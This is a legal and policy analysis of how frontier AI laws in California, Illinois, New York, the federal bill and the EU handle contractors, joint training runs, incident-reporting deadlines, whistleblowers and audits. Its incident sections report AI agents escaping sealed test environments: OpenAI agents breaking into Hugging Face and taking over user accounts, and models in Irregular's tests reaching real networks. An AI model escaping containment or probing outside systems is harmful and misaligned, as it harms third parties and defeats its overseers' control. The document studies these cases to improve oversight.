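The wording is close to the federal court rule on injunctions, so judges have some experience with it. A cloud company that knew about the order and kept the training job running would probably be participating, and so would a data firm that kept sending problems for the same model. The data firm could presumably still supply the developer's other projects. A contractor that broke the order would face the same fines as the developer, and a wilful violation could be punished by up to ten years in prison.

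Contractors might not hear about the order in time, because the government serves it on the developer and the bill does not require anyone to tell them. The Secretary must publish final orders but not provisional ones. A contractor without actual notice could lawfully continue the work that worried the government. The bill could require the developer to send the order to every contractor working on the model.

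The contractor would also have fewer rights than the developer, because only the developer can apply for the expedited hearing on a provisional order or ask the Secretary to lift an order early. A cloud company could lose its biggest customer's business for weeks without the right to do either.

The bill does not require ordinary contractors or compute providers to report anything. The 72-hour deadline for reporting critical safety incidents applies to frontier developers. A contractor could use the bill's confidential reporting channel as a "member of the public", but the official in charge must review developers' reports and can choose whether to review the public's. Oddly, a cloud company that learned a developer was defying an emergency order would have to stop helping the developer but would not have to tell anyone.

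States could perhaps fill this gap. The bill stops them from putting new duties on "artificial intelligence developers", which it defines as entities that build, design, code, produce, train or own AI models. A company that only rents out chips does none of these things, so California could apparently still require it to report large rentals. A company like Google, which rents out chips and also trains models, would have a better argument that the bill protects it from such a requirement.

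### Whether a second report is worth the trouble

The value of a second report depends on whether the two companies tend to miss the same things. If each misses half of all faults, independently of the other, together they miss only a quarter. If both miss the same faults because they rely on the same mistaken belief, the second report adds nothing.

The 2026 incidents give some support to both possibilities. Anthropic and Irregular both had access to the transcripts, and neither noticed the problem for months. But once Anthropic found it, Irregular could work out who else was affected, which is how Meta learned of its own breach. This evidence is thin, but it suggests that contractors' reports are more useful for alerting others to a known fault than for detecting one.

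Duplicate reports are probably a minor nuisance. If every company involved had reported the open networks, an official would have received four reports and learned from Irregular's why the other three looked alike. Officials could easily match the reports if each listed the model, the supplier and the date. Routine paperwork from every supplier would be much worse, because officials would have to read all of it and most would contain nothing useful.

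Confidentiality is a harder problem. A tester's report might describe an unreleased model, which the tester's contract may forbid. A statute can override the contract, and the federal bill would limit access to incident reports to officials with a specific need to know. But a developer that expects its tester to report to the government may give the tester less access or do more of the testing itself. Fewer outsiders could then end up examining the model.

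The burden on small suppliers is a good reason not to treat them all alike. A firm with a dozen employees who grade chemistry answers can reasonably have a duty to tell its customer about a problem, but it should not need a lawyer who follows frontier AI legislation in three states. Duties could follow what each kind of supplier is likely to know:

| Supplier | What it may know before the lead company | A duty that would fit |
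|---|---|---|
| Testing firm | A fault that affects several customers | Report serious faults directly, naming every affected customer |
| Compute provider | The scale of a customer's rentals, or a break-in at the data centre | Confirm the size of large rentals and report serious break-ins |
| Data supplier | Theft of its customers' instructions, or careless work by its own staff | Tell the lead company, under a clause the law requires |
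| Maintainers of free software | Tampering with a library | None, but a protected way to report voluntarily |

The direct duties would fall on relatively few companies, most of which are used to handling security questions. Compute providers would mostly send figures they already have.

These duties would also require a list of contractors, which the state disclosure statements do not include. Without it, an official who received no report from a tester could not tell whether the tester had found nothing, had ignored the law, or had never worked on the model.

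## Who counts as the developer when several parties train one model

A company can file a list of contractors only if it is clear which company has to file. The views described so far mostly assume that one party stands out because it started the run, sells the model, or will outlast both the run and the model. But a company may continue training a model that an unrelated company began, several companies may train a model as equals, or strangers may train one over the internet. In some of these cases, different parties count as the developer under different laws, and in others possibly nobody does.

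### One company continues another's model

Suppose company A trains a model with 7 × 10^25 operations and publishes the weights. Company B, which has no ties to A, downloads them, trains the model further with 5 × 10^25 operations and sells the result. The finished model took 1.2 × 10^26 operations, which is above the American threshold, although neither company performed that many.

Under California's definition, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, a model's total training compute includes its original training run and any material modifications, such as further training, that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". B therefore has a frontier model, because B applied the modifications and the phrase does not require the preceding model to be B's own.

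Whether B is a frontier developer is less clear. The developer must be a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the same specification, and that phrase can be read in two ways.

| | Whole-model reading | Own-use reading |
|---|---|---|
| What counts for B | A's run and B's additions | Only the computing that B used |
| B's total | 1.2 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^25 |
| A's total | 7 × 10^25 | 7 × 10^25 |
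| Frontier developer | B | Nobody |

A's total is the same on both readings, because A did not apply B's modifications.

The argument for the own-use reading is that the words "has used" would otherwise add very little, since the definition already requires the person to have trained a frontier model. A lead company that rents chips does use them, but A finished its run before B had the weights, so it would be odd to say that B used A's computing.

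Two arguments support the whole-model reading. The legislature deliberately counted the original run, and the own-use reading would make the law easy to avoid, since one company could stop at 9.9 × 10^25 operations, publish the weights and leave the rest of the training to someone else. A court could adopt either reading. New York copied California's wording, so its law has the same ambiguity.

The Illinois act, as posted on the state General Assembly's website, omits the words "the person has used". It defines a frontier developer as a person who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications", and those specifications include the original run. B is therefore probably a frontier developer in Illinois, and A probably isn't.

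The clause that Illinois senators deleted in May would not have changed this, because it covered only modified versions of a frontier model, and A's model, at 7 × 10^25, was never a frontier model. The clause appeared in Senator Mary Edly-Allen's version of the bill. Under it, the company that originally trained a frontier model was not a frontier developer when an unaffiliated person modified the model. The person who modified it was a frontier developer if they met the definition for their own version.

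The sentence protecting the original company was also too broad. Read literally, it could have let a large developer lose its status entirely once someone else fine-tuned its open model. The drafters presumably meant only that the developer would not be responsible for the fine-tuned version.

The whole-model reading can also burden firms that do very little training. Suppose the published model took 1.5 × 10^26 operations and a small medical software firm adds 10^22, about a fifteen-thousandth as much, to make the model better at reading doctors' notes. The firm has arguably trained a frontier model and must publish a transparency report before selling it, unless a court considers the change immaterial. The own-use reading would spare this firm, but it would also spare a company that added 9 × 10^25. The state rules on a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model don't solve this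 problem, because they apply only to existing frontier developers.

The state laws set no threshold for the modification itself. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) points out that California's vetoed SB 1047 had one, which applied when somebody further developed a model that the bill already covered.

### The European one-third rule

The EU has a threshold of this kind, though only in guidelines. If an outside company modifies a model using more than a third of the compute used to train the original, the European Commission treats this as an indicator that the changes have significantly altered the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

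A third of A's 7 × 10^25 is about 2.3 × 10^25. B used 5 × 10^25, more than twice that, so it becomes the provider of the modified model if it places that model on the EU market. A's model was presumed to have systemic risk because it was above 10^25, and the Commission presumes the same of B's version. B must therefore notify the Commission, assess the risks and report serious incidents. The Commission's reason is that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risk.

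Company A remains the provider of its own version if it placed that version on the market. Slaughter and May note in their summary of the guidelines that both companies may have duties. Company B's technical documentation needs to cover only the modification, so anyone who wants the full history has to read both companies' files.

B needs A's figure to do this calculation. If B can't find out or estimate how much computing A used, the Commission replaces the cutoff of a third of A's total with a third of the systemic-risk threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Suppose B had added only 10^25 operations, well below a third of A's actual total but three times the substitute cutoff. B would then become a provider mainly because A had not disclosed its figure. The Commission might already have A's total from A's own notification, but the guidelines don't provide for sharing it with B.

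The rule also has a gap near the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Under the Commission's preliminary guidelines of April 2025, an outside company that modified a model below the threshold would have become the provider of a systemic-risk model if its additions took the combined training compute past the threshold (summarised in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, 2025). The final guidelines do not repeat this test.

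Suppose A trains a model with 9 × 10^24 operations and B adds 2.5 × 10^24. The total of 1.15 × 10^25 is above the threshold, but B's addition is only 28% of A's original run. The draft would have made B the provider, while the final one-third indicator does not. A's own version never reached the threshold, so no one is responsible for the larger model.

A series of modifications can have a similar effect. If three unconnected companies each add 2 × 10^25 operations to A's original 7 × 10^25, the total reaches 1.3 × 10^26, but each addition is less than a third of the original. The one-third figure is only an indicator, so the Commission could still decide that one of these changes was significant.

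The one-third rule does not cover training done by or for the original provider, so A would have been the only provider if it had paid B to do the extra training. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), which compares the draft with the final text, notes that an original provider's later work never creates a new model.

INTELLECT-2 is a small real example of training in succession. Prime Intellect, an American company, started from QwQ-32B, an open model by Alibaba, and used a network of contributors to train it further. Prime Intellect is clearly the modifier, because it organised the work and released the result. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) reports that later tests suggested INTELLECT-2 was worse than QwQ-32B, although the cause was unclear. Extra computing is therefore only a rough sign that a model's abilities have grown.

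### Three equal partners

Now suppose three companies train a model together and each contributes 4 × 10^25 operations, for a total of 1.2 × 10^26. They agree on the design, the data and the start date, and no company can overrule the others. They do not set up a joint company like Newco.

Under California law, the result is clearly a frontier model, and each partner helped to initiate its training. But each contributed only 40% of the threshold computing power. If "the person has used" refers only to a partner's own contribution, none of them is a frontier developer.

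California's attorney general would have two good replies. First, in the code the singular includes the plural, so the phrase could cover what the three partners used together. Second, each partner used all the chips, because it helped decide what every chip did. Both arguments are stronger here than against company B, which had no part in planning A's run. If either succeeded, each partner would be a frontier developer, and there might be three transparency reports on one model.

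Illinois reaches a clearer answer in three steps:

1. The partners are a "group of persons acting in concert", so the law can treat them as one person.
2. That person trained a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations, which makes it a frontier developer.
3. If each partner had $200 million in revenue last year, the group had $600 million. That makes it a large frontier developer, although no partner would be one alone.

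Unlike with Newco, nobody has to show that one party controls another, because the group is itself the developer. Counting the members' revenue as the group's still takes some interpretation, but it seems the natural reading.

The disclosure statement asks for a principal place of business and a list of owners, and an informal group has neither. Enforcement might be easier than filing, though. The Illinois General Assembly's text allows a $1,000 daily penalty for a missing statement against "any person" who develops such a model in the state. The state could presumably pursue whichever partner was easiest to reach, which gives all three a reason to make sure somebody files.

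In the EU, each partner's contribution is already four times the threshold for systemic risk, so only the identity of the provider is in doubt. The Commission would usually name the coordinator as the provider, but this group has none, so the Commission could name the consortium instead. If the partners each released the model under their own names, there would be another difficulty, because the definition of "placing on the market" covers only the model's first release in the EU. On a literal reading, the company that released first would be the provider, and the other two could avoid that status by releasing later. The Commission would probably resist that result, since all three developed the model.

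The partners could also train three separate models with 4 × 10^25 operations each and then average the weights. The Commission's guidelines add up the computing used for all the merged models, so the total would still be 1.2 × 10^26. The American definitions refer in the singular to "the original training run" and to modifications of "a preceding foundation model". A company could therefore argue that only one of the three runs counts, plus the averaging, which takes hardly any computing. The argument is strained, but a few extra words in the statutes would rule it out.

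More than a thousand researchers in the BigScience collaboration helped create the open model BLOOM, released in 2022. Hugging Face coordinated the work, and the model was trained on a French public supercomputer. Under the Commission's approach, Hugging Face would usually be the provider, but there would also be a case for treating the consortium as the provider because the model came out under BigScience's name. BLOOM took roughly 4 × 10^23 operations, far too few for the frontier rules to apply. The members of a consortium above the threshold should agree in writing who the provider is before they start.

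### Strangers on the internet

Some groups train models on computers owned by many people and connected by ordinary internet links. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest run of this kind up to March 2026. Anyone with at least eight NVIDIA B200 chips could join. Each participant trained a copy of the model on assigned data for about 20 minutes, then compressed the changes to the weights and uploaded them. A validator tested samples of these updates to see whether they improved the model's predictions, and chose up to 20 updates for each round. Everyone then applied the average of the chosen updates and began again. Participants earned rewards through Bittensor, a blockchain network.

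At least 70 participants contributed over the whole run, about 17 of them in an average round. *Agora* (2026) describes a later run that used many more machines to train a much smaller model, Pluralis-8B. That run lasted 40 days and used 330 contributors' machines, mostly with consumer graphics chips, and a few belonging to the operator.

The formula given earlier (6 × weights × pieces of text) lets us compare these runs with two earlier ones that admitted only approved participants.

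| Model | Weights | Pieces of text | Estimated FLOP | Who could join |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6.0 × 10^22 | Approved participants |
| Psyche Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | Approved participants |
| Covenant-72B (March 2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | Anyone |
| Pluralis-8B (July 2026) | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 2.6 × 10^22 | Anyone |

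Covenant-72B, the largest of the four, used about 1/210 of the American threshold of 10^26 operations. In a full round, 20 participants processed about 236 million pieces of text in 21 minutes, using roughly 10^20 operations. At that rate, they would take about 39 years to reach the threshold. Reaching it in 96 days, like the 30,000-chip cluster in the earlier example, would take about 3,000 participants with eight chips each. Every participant has to download all the chosen updates, so a network that combined thousands of updates in each round would need a different design.

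Covenant-72B is also well below the EU's systemic-risk threshold. Its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP, the Commission's indicator that an AI model is general-purpose. Pluralis-8B is below both levels.

Distance between the machines is not a legal problem in itself. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) discusses how a large company could split a ten-gigawatt run among ten linked data centres. Because the company would own all ten, it would be as easy to identify as the developer as if it had used a single data centre.

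Even Covenant-72B, which was trained on computing supplied by strangers, had an organiser. Covenant AI, the company that released the model, chose its design and data and decided how to train it. The company lengthened the training schedule when fewer participants turned up, changed another setting when progress slowed, and did the final fine-tuning itself. If the run had been large enough, Covenant AI would have counted as initiating it in the American sense, although in California it might have argued that only the participants used the computing. In the EU it would be the provider, because it released the model under its own name.

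*Agora* describes a cluster that "no single entity owns or orchestrates". But somebody designed the protocol and ran the operator's machines, and the model is named after Pluralis, the company behind the system, so an official would know whom to contact.

Suppose an anonymous programmer publishes the training software and 3,000 participants vote on every setting. Together they perform 1.2 × 10^26 operations, an average of 4 × 10^22 each. If California's law counts only the computing power each person used, nobody is close to qualifying as a frontier developer. Under Illinois law, the participants might count as acting in concert, since they all know which model they are training and follow the same rules. But it would be absurd to treat 3,000 strangers as one developer and take enforcement action against someone who contributed eight chips.

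The EU could wait for a company to build the model into a product and treat that company as the provider, as the Commission already does when a model's maker has excluded the EU market. The Commission's guidelines do not cover a model without an identifiable maker.

An investigator would have some unusual advantages with a network like Covenant's. The blockchain records which accounts took part, and participants had to store their updates with Cloudflare, an ordinary company that can answer a court order. But accounts can change hands, which is why Lidin and colleagues could give only a minimum count of 70 participants.

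*Distributed and Decentralised Training* suggests that governments may not need to intervene if decentralised AI stays well behind the frontier and good defences exist. That seems reasonable for pretraining at present. But the paper also notes that later training, such as reinforcement learning, suits these networks particularly well because the participants don't need to communicate as much. A network that could never pretrain a frontier model might download an open one and improve it. If training the open model had already taken more than 10^26 operations, the network would have a frontier model from the start, at least on the whole-model reading. A frontier model with no obvious developer seems more likely to arise this way than from 3,000 strangers training one from scratch.

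### Common rules for counting

Many of these disagreements come from different ways of counting. Casper and colleagues propose seven principles for a common standard:

- Count everything the developer spends on the way to the final system.
- Leave out resources that already exist and are openly available.
- Leave out work done only to reduce risks to society.
- Allow reasonable estimates.
- Require an itemised report.
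- Set separate thresholds for cost and computing.
- Update the rules regularly.

Casper and colleagues define a developer so that the term can include several legal entities in a formal partnership. They chose this definition to prevent companies from splitting a project to stay below a threshold. Under it, the three equal partners would count as one developer with 1.2 × 10^26 operations, much as in Illinois.

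Under Casper and colleagues' principles, B would report only its own 5 × 10^25 operations and leave out A's 7 × 10^25, because A published its weights. If B had bought the same weights privately, it would presumably have to count A's operations too and would be above the threshold, even though the model would be the same. Casper and colleagues defend the exclusion because records of how people made open resources are often poor and anyone can use those resources anyway. The Commission, by contrast, includes the computing behind any existing weights a provider starts from.

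Casper and colleagues saw that a company could abuse the exclusion by publishing a half-trained model and then continuing to train it. They suggest that regulators might still count anything the developer itself released within, say, the previous six months. Since a developer can include formal partners, this would also stop A and B from abusing the exclusion under a formal agreement, though not under an informal understanding.

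The two approaches also differ on distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of another, often stronger, "teacher" model. Suppose a company trains a teacher with 9 × 10^25 operations and uses it to train a smaller model with 2 × 10^25. Casper and colleagues would count both, for a total of 1.1 × 10^26. They praised the Commission's draft for counting the teacher's training, but the final guidelines exclude it. In the EU, the smaller model's total would be 2 × 10^25, plus the computing used to generate the teacher's outputs if those outputs weren't public.

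The separate cost threshold would be useful when several companies share the work. A company that pays to query another firm's model may not know how much computing the answers took, but it knows what it paid, and an auditor can check the invoice. A cost total would also reflect a data contractor's work better than a computing total, because examples handwritten by specialists take almost no computing but can cost a great deal.

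Itemised reports look like the most useful part of the proposal for joint runs. The company would describe each activity, show its calculation and justify anything it left out. A regulator could also ask which company did each activity, then compare the entries with the compute providers' own estimates, which *Governing Through the Cloud* calls "compute accounting". If three partners each reported 4 × 10^25 operations and a provider's records showed 7 × 10^25 for one of them, the regulator would know which partner to ask about the difference.

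Even if better counting settled how large a model is, a statute would still have to say who is responsible for it. One workable rule would count all the training compute behind the weights and make a company responsible for its version if its own training either took the total past the threshold or added more than a third to the total of a model already above it. Equal partners would all be responsible until they named one of themselves. Under this rule, B would be responsible in the American example and in the European example that the Commission's guidelines miss, and the medical software firm would not be responsible. The rule would need a small minimum contribution, since otherwise a firm could become responsible by adding a trivial amount to somebody else's model at 9.9999 × 10^25.

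## Who must report when a contractor sees an incident first

Even when it is clear which company is the developer, a contractor may know about an incident weeks before that company does. The American reporting deadlines start only when the developer learns of the incident.

### When the deadlines begin

Each law describes the starting point a little differently.

| | Deadline | What starts it | If there is imminent danger |
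|---|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days | The developer "discovering" the incident | 24 hours |
| Illinois | 72 hours | The developer learning enough facts for a reasonable belief | 24 hours |
| Federal bill | 72 hours | Same as Illinois | 24 hours |
| EU Code of Practice | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The signatory becoming aware that its model was involved | No separate deadline |

Because AGORA's copy of California's law uses the word "discovering", a developer could argue that it discovers an incident only when its investigation has confirmed what happened. The Illinois General Assembly's text makes that argument harder, because the 72 hours begin once the developer has the facts, even if nobody there has concluded that they amount to an incident. The U.S. House of Representatives bill uses the same test as Illinois. All three texts let a developer amend its report, so it could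 file based on a contractor's warning and correct the details later.

The 24-hour report goes to the police or another authority that can respond. Its deadline also starts when the developer discovers the danger, so a contractor that knows people are in danger has no deadline under any of the three texts.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the Code of Practice sets specific deadlines for doing so. Signatories commit to a first report within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death, and fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment.

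Suppose a testing firm is running a large developer's frontier model in March 2027. The model escapes from the test network and interferes with a factory machine, which seriously injures a worker. An engineer at the testing firm realises this on 1 March. The firm emails the developer a full account on 11 March, and the developer finishes checking it on 16 March. The report is then due on these dates:

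| | If only the developer's own knowledge counts | If the contractor's knowledge counts too |
|---|---|---|
| California | 31 March | 16 March |
| Illinois | 14 March | 4 March |
| EU Code of Practice | 26 March | 16 March |

California's attorney general could argue that the developer discovered the incident when it read the email, which would move the first date to 26 March. In Illinois, if the contractor's knowledge counted as the developer's, the deadline would fall a week before the developer heard about the incident.

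### Whether a contractor's knowledge counts as the developer's

The frontier laws do not address this, so a court would probably turn to the law of agency, which covers agents who act for another party, the principal, under that party's control. American courts generally treat a principal as knowing what its agent knows if the fact matters to the agent's work, a rule called imputation. Under the version in California's Civil Code, principal and agent each have notice of whatever the other knows and ought, with ordinary care, to pass on.

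Payment alone does not make a contractor the developer's agent. A freelance engineer who works in the developer's office and takes daily instructions is probably an agent, at least for that work, while a cloud company that rents the same chips to anyone probably isn't. Irregular is somewhere in between, because it designs its own scenarios and networks but runs them on a customer's model for that customer's purposes. Even if the contract calls Irregular independent, a court would look at how much control the customer really had.

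If Irregular was Anthropic's agent, anything Irregular's engineers knew about an open network in Anthropic's tests would probably count as Anthropic's knowledge, because keeping the network closed was central to Irregular's job. It would be harder to argue that either company knew what was in transcripts nobody had read.

Imputation also has an exception for confidential information, so a principal is not normally taken to know what its agent has a duty to someone else to keep secret. If Irregular had first noticed the fault in OpenAI's tests and promised OpenAI confidentiality, Anthropic would not have been treated as knowing about it. The doctrine is therefore weakest when one fault affects several customers, which is when a contractor's knowledge is most useful.

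A court also might not impute a contractor's knowledge to the developer at all. Courts mostly use imputation to settle disputes over contracts and injuries, where someone has to bear a loss. It would be harsher to fine a company up to $1 million for missing a deadline that passed before it knew of the incident. My tentative reading is that a contractor's knowledge starts the clock only when the contractor works much like the developer's own staff. A developer that instructed its contractors not to tell it about incidents would still be taking a risk, because courts often treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge.

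EU data protection law handles the same problem with two deadlines. A processor that becomes aware of a personal data breach must tell the controller without undue delay, and the controller then has 72 hours to tell the regulator. European data protection authorities treat the controller as aware once the processor has told it.

A frontier AI law could copy this and set a deadline for the contractor to tell the developer. If the testing firm in the example had 24 hours to tell the developer, and the developer then had 72 hours to report, the state would receive the report by 5 March, nine days earlier than under the current Illinois rule. Nobody would have to report an incident they did not know about.

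### Who found out first in 2026

The year's best-known incident, the break-in at Hugging Face, did not involve a testing contractor. Mondaq's *When An AI Agent Escapes The Sandbox* attributes the break-in to an internal OpenAI evaluation. Avcioglu's (2026) summary of OpenAI's technical report, in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents*, also places the test on the company's own research infrastructure.

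OpenAI's agents were active inside Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, told law enforcement, and announced it on 16 July without knowing whose agents they were. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, told Hugging Face on 20 July and made a public announcement on 21 July. Hugging Face therefore knew about the incident at least three days before OpenAI did, although OpenAI controlled the models, the test and the computers where the incident began.

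The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports that an independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, found evidence that the agents had taken over two Hugging Face user accounts and probed the site from 13 May, almost two months before the July breach. OpenAI said it had already disclosed the 13 May event and had privately told Hugging Face about his findings. Researchers saw no evidence that the earlier probing led to a breach, but Wiedermann-Moeller thinks that catching it in May could have prevented the July attack.

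In Irregular's tests, by contrast, a contractor had built the environment.

| Incident | Who ran the environment | Who found out first | Who told whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July | OpenAI | Hugging Face | Hugging Face told law enforcement and the public |
| Three Claude cases found in July | Irregular | Anthropic | Anthropic told Irregular and the affected organisations, then the public |
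| Claude case from January | Irregular | Anthropic | Anthropic told the public |
| Meta's case | Irregular | Irregular | Irregular told Meta |

Meta's case is the only one in which the contractor seems to have known before the developer. Irregular heard of the fault from Anthropic on 27 July, and Meta disclosed the incident publicly on 5 August. If the incident had been reportable in a state with a 72-hour deadline, exactly when Irregular identified Meta's case and passed the news on during those nine days would have mattered a good deal.

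This sample is small, and it is skewed because a contractor that noticed a fault and kept quiet would leave no public record. These cases therefore cannot show how often contractors know first. They are better evidence that developers miss faults. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI acknowledged some incidents only after third parties had made them public.

The American frontier AI laws probably did not require a report in any of these cases. GovAI's September 2026 policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, reports that California officials said the Hugging Face incident fell below the state's threshold. OpenAI did notify the EU. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers that incident reportable under the AI Act but warns that future incidents may not be.

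The federal bill would have made a difference in the Hugging Face case, because it has no injury requirement for loss of control. Agents that leave a sealed test and break into another company surely qualify, if at least one of the models was above the computing threshold. The Irregular cases are harder because those models were looking for a target they had been told to attack, on a network their prompts described as closed. A developer could say that it never lost control of the model and that a contractor had merely put the model in the wrong environment.

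Other laws sometimes require the contractor itself to report. The news outlet CNA explained in September that all 50 states require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain kinds of personal information. Mercor, the data supplier that attackers reached in the spring, would have had to do this for any such information it lost, but those laws did not require it to tell an AI regulator that its customers' training methods might have leaked. Listed companies must also disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors, but a fault in a test network could be dangerous without much effect on a large company's finances.

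### Protection for a contractor's staff

An engineer at a testing firm can report an incident without waiting for the firm or the developer to do so. California and Illinois both accept reports from the public, on much the same terms as the federal bill. Reporting is still risky for the engineer, because the developer may have a confidentiality agreement with the firm and could hire a different one.

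Illinois protects a "covered employee", meaning an employee responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not retaliate against such an employee for warning the authorities of a catastrophic risk or a violation of the act, or sign a contract that prevents the warning. The definition doesn't specify who the employer must be, so a literal reading might include an engineer at Irregular, who assesses such risks as part of the job.

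The act's term "employee" probably doesn't include contractors' staff. The act requires developers to notify all covered employees of their rights, for instance with a notice in the developer's own workplaces, which suggests that the legislators had the developer's staff in mind. The section on audits also mentions a developer's "employees, and its contractors" separately. If "employee" included contractors' staff, there would have been little need to add "contractors".

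California uses almost the same definition, and the history of its law makes the literal reading even harder to defend. The July 2025 draft of SB 53 did cover contractors. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of that draft by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes a ban on contracts that would stop certain suppliers from disclosing a catastrophic risk or a violation. The ban would have protected organisations whose goods or services related to assessing, managing or addressing catastrophic risk, along with their employees, if they went to the Attorney General, a federal authority or the developer. Irregular would have qualified, but a firm that recruits people to grade literature answers probably would not have.

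The same draft would have required developers to publish any limits they placed on a tester's freedom to talk to the public or government officials. The enacted law requires large developers to disclose only the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

Legislators removed the contractor protection late in the process. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* found that dozens of lines changed between 2 and 5 September 2025. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, said he could not recall the details. An expert panel convened by Governor Newsom had recommended protecting contractors and third parties as well as employees.

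Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a group that co-sponsored the bill, defended narrower coverage. He argued that if too many people had protection, more of them might use it unfairly against the companies, and said that the group took the labs' concerns about trade secrets seriously. This worry is reasonable for leaks to the press or competitors, but it is a weaker objection to the July draft, which protected suppliers only when they spoke to the authorities or the developer. The final law also exempts whistleblowers' reports from public records requests.

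The bill's sponsors had earlier made a good argument for the other side in a statement quoted in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53* (2025). They wrote that AI researchers and engineers would probably be the first to know about a serious risk, but that company contracts might prevent them from reporting it. This applies equally to engineers at a testing firm, who may be restricted by two companies' contracts.

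The Institute for Law & AI concludes that California's whistleblower protections don't cover contractors or evaluation firms, though someone who works full-time for one company on a long contract might persuade a court that they are an employee. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) advises developers to be more cautious. It cites California's broad definition of "employee" and its rules on joint employers, and suggests that developers check whether their contractors' practices comply.

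California's general whistleblower law protects all employees, including those at a testing firm, from retaliation by their own employer, but only when they report what they reasonably believe is a violation of law. If an engineer sees an incident that the developer has not yet discovered, the developer hasn't missed a reporting deadline, so there may be no violation to report. The law also applies only to people with California employment contracts, which would exclude most engineers in Tel Aviv.

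California's whistleblower rules are wider than its reporting rules in one respect, because they cover catastrophic risks from any of a frontier developer's foundation models, including those trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Assuming that Anthropic has trained at least one model above that threshold, a safety engineer there could be protected for warning about a smaller Claude model, but an engineer testing the same model at Irregular would not be.

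Other places protect more people. The Institute for Law & AI notes that New York's general whistleblower law covers contractors and reports of dangers that break no law. The EU's whistleblower directive covers people who work for a company's contractors, subcontractors and suppliers. But these rules mostly protect individuals. Employment law was not designed to deal with retaliation against a firm, such as a testing firm losing its largest customer after reporting a fault.

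### Proposals for wider reporting

A September brief from GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, recommends extending mandatory incident reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. Serious cases would get an independent investigation. Developers would have to preserve specified data, plan fixes and share the lessons with the industry, and someone would check that they had made the fixes. The brief's author, Zaheed Kara, also calls for more reliable ways to tell whose AI agent did something, which would have helped Hugging Face in July, and for trials of "safe harbor" arrangements to encourage early and candid reports.

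None of the seven recommendations mentions contractors, but several would make contractors' knowledge more important. Contractors do much of their work during training and evaluation, when the present laws require few reports. Their knowledge would matter even more for near misses, which *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) defines as events that could have caused harm but did not. A test network with an open connection that no model used would presumably count, and the firm that built it might be the only one able to notice the connection.

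Reporting every near miss could produce too many reports. Anthropic found six runs that reached real systems among the 141,006 it reviewed, or about one in 23,500. Suppose that 1% of those runs had taken place on a network with an unintended connection. If each counted as a near miss, Anthropic would have had to file about 1,400 reports, nearly all about the same mistake. Requiring one report for each fault, with an estimate of how many runs it affected, would avoid this.

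Opponents can also argue that American law already covers cases where somebody suffers a concrete loss. Besides the rules on data breaches and investors, CNA mentions the Federal Trade Commission's power to act against companies that mislead people about the safety of their products. Opponents can add that wider rules would make developers spend time documenting events that hurt nobody, and that each report would create another record of security weaknesses that could be stolen. The risk of theft is a good reason to keep technical details out of the first report. However, the existing rules would not have required anyone to tell Irregular's other customers that their tests might have the same fault.

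A more awkward objection is that companies may avoid looking for what they would have to report, which Ball and Ramakrishnan raised against capability triggers. Anthropic reviewed its old transcripts voluntarily, and a company that expected a fine for each discovery might not have done so. GovAI's safe harbor is meant to address this. It would need to include contractors, because a tester that admits a fault early risks losing several customers at once. Protection from a government fine would do little about that risk unless the developers also agreed not to punish the tester for the admission.

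## What an auditor can examine inside a contractor

An audit could uncover a fault that a contractor has not noticed or does not want to admit. Illinois will require annual audits of large frontier developers from 2028, but much of the work on a training run takes place at other firms, on their own machines and under their own managers.

### The Illinois audit from start to finish

The developer chooses, hires and pays the auditor. A company that has just become a large frontier developer has 90 days before the duty begins. Under the Illinois General Assembly's text, the auditor must have experience employing or contracting with specialists in frontier model safety, so it can presumably bring in outside experts.

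The ban on financial interests between auditor and developer does not extend to the developer's contractors, so an auditing firm could own part of the data supplier whose work it was assessing. The audit report must disclose the conflicts of interest of the people who worked on the audit, but the text does not mention conflicts of the firm itself.

The text limits the audit to "the requirements of this Section", although Skadden and Cooley both describe it as covering compliance with the act. The auditor would check whether a developer had followed its own safety framework, which must describe how the developer identifies and responds to incidents. It would not directly check whether the developer had reported an incident within 72 hours, because the reporting deadlines are in a different section.

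The framework brings some contractors into the audit. It describes third-party risk assessment, which covers testing firms, and how the developer protects unreleased weights, which covers compute providers because their machines often hold those weights. No item obviously covers data suppliers.

Each developer writes its own framework and so largely sets the standard that the auditor applies. If a developer's framework committed it to having every test network checked before use, the auditor would look for records of those checks. Without that commitment, the auditor might not count an unchecked network as a failure.

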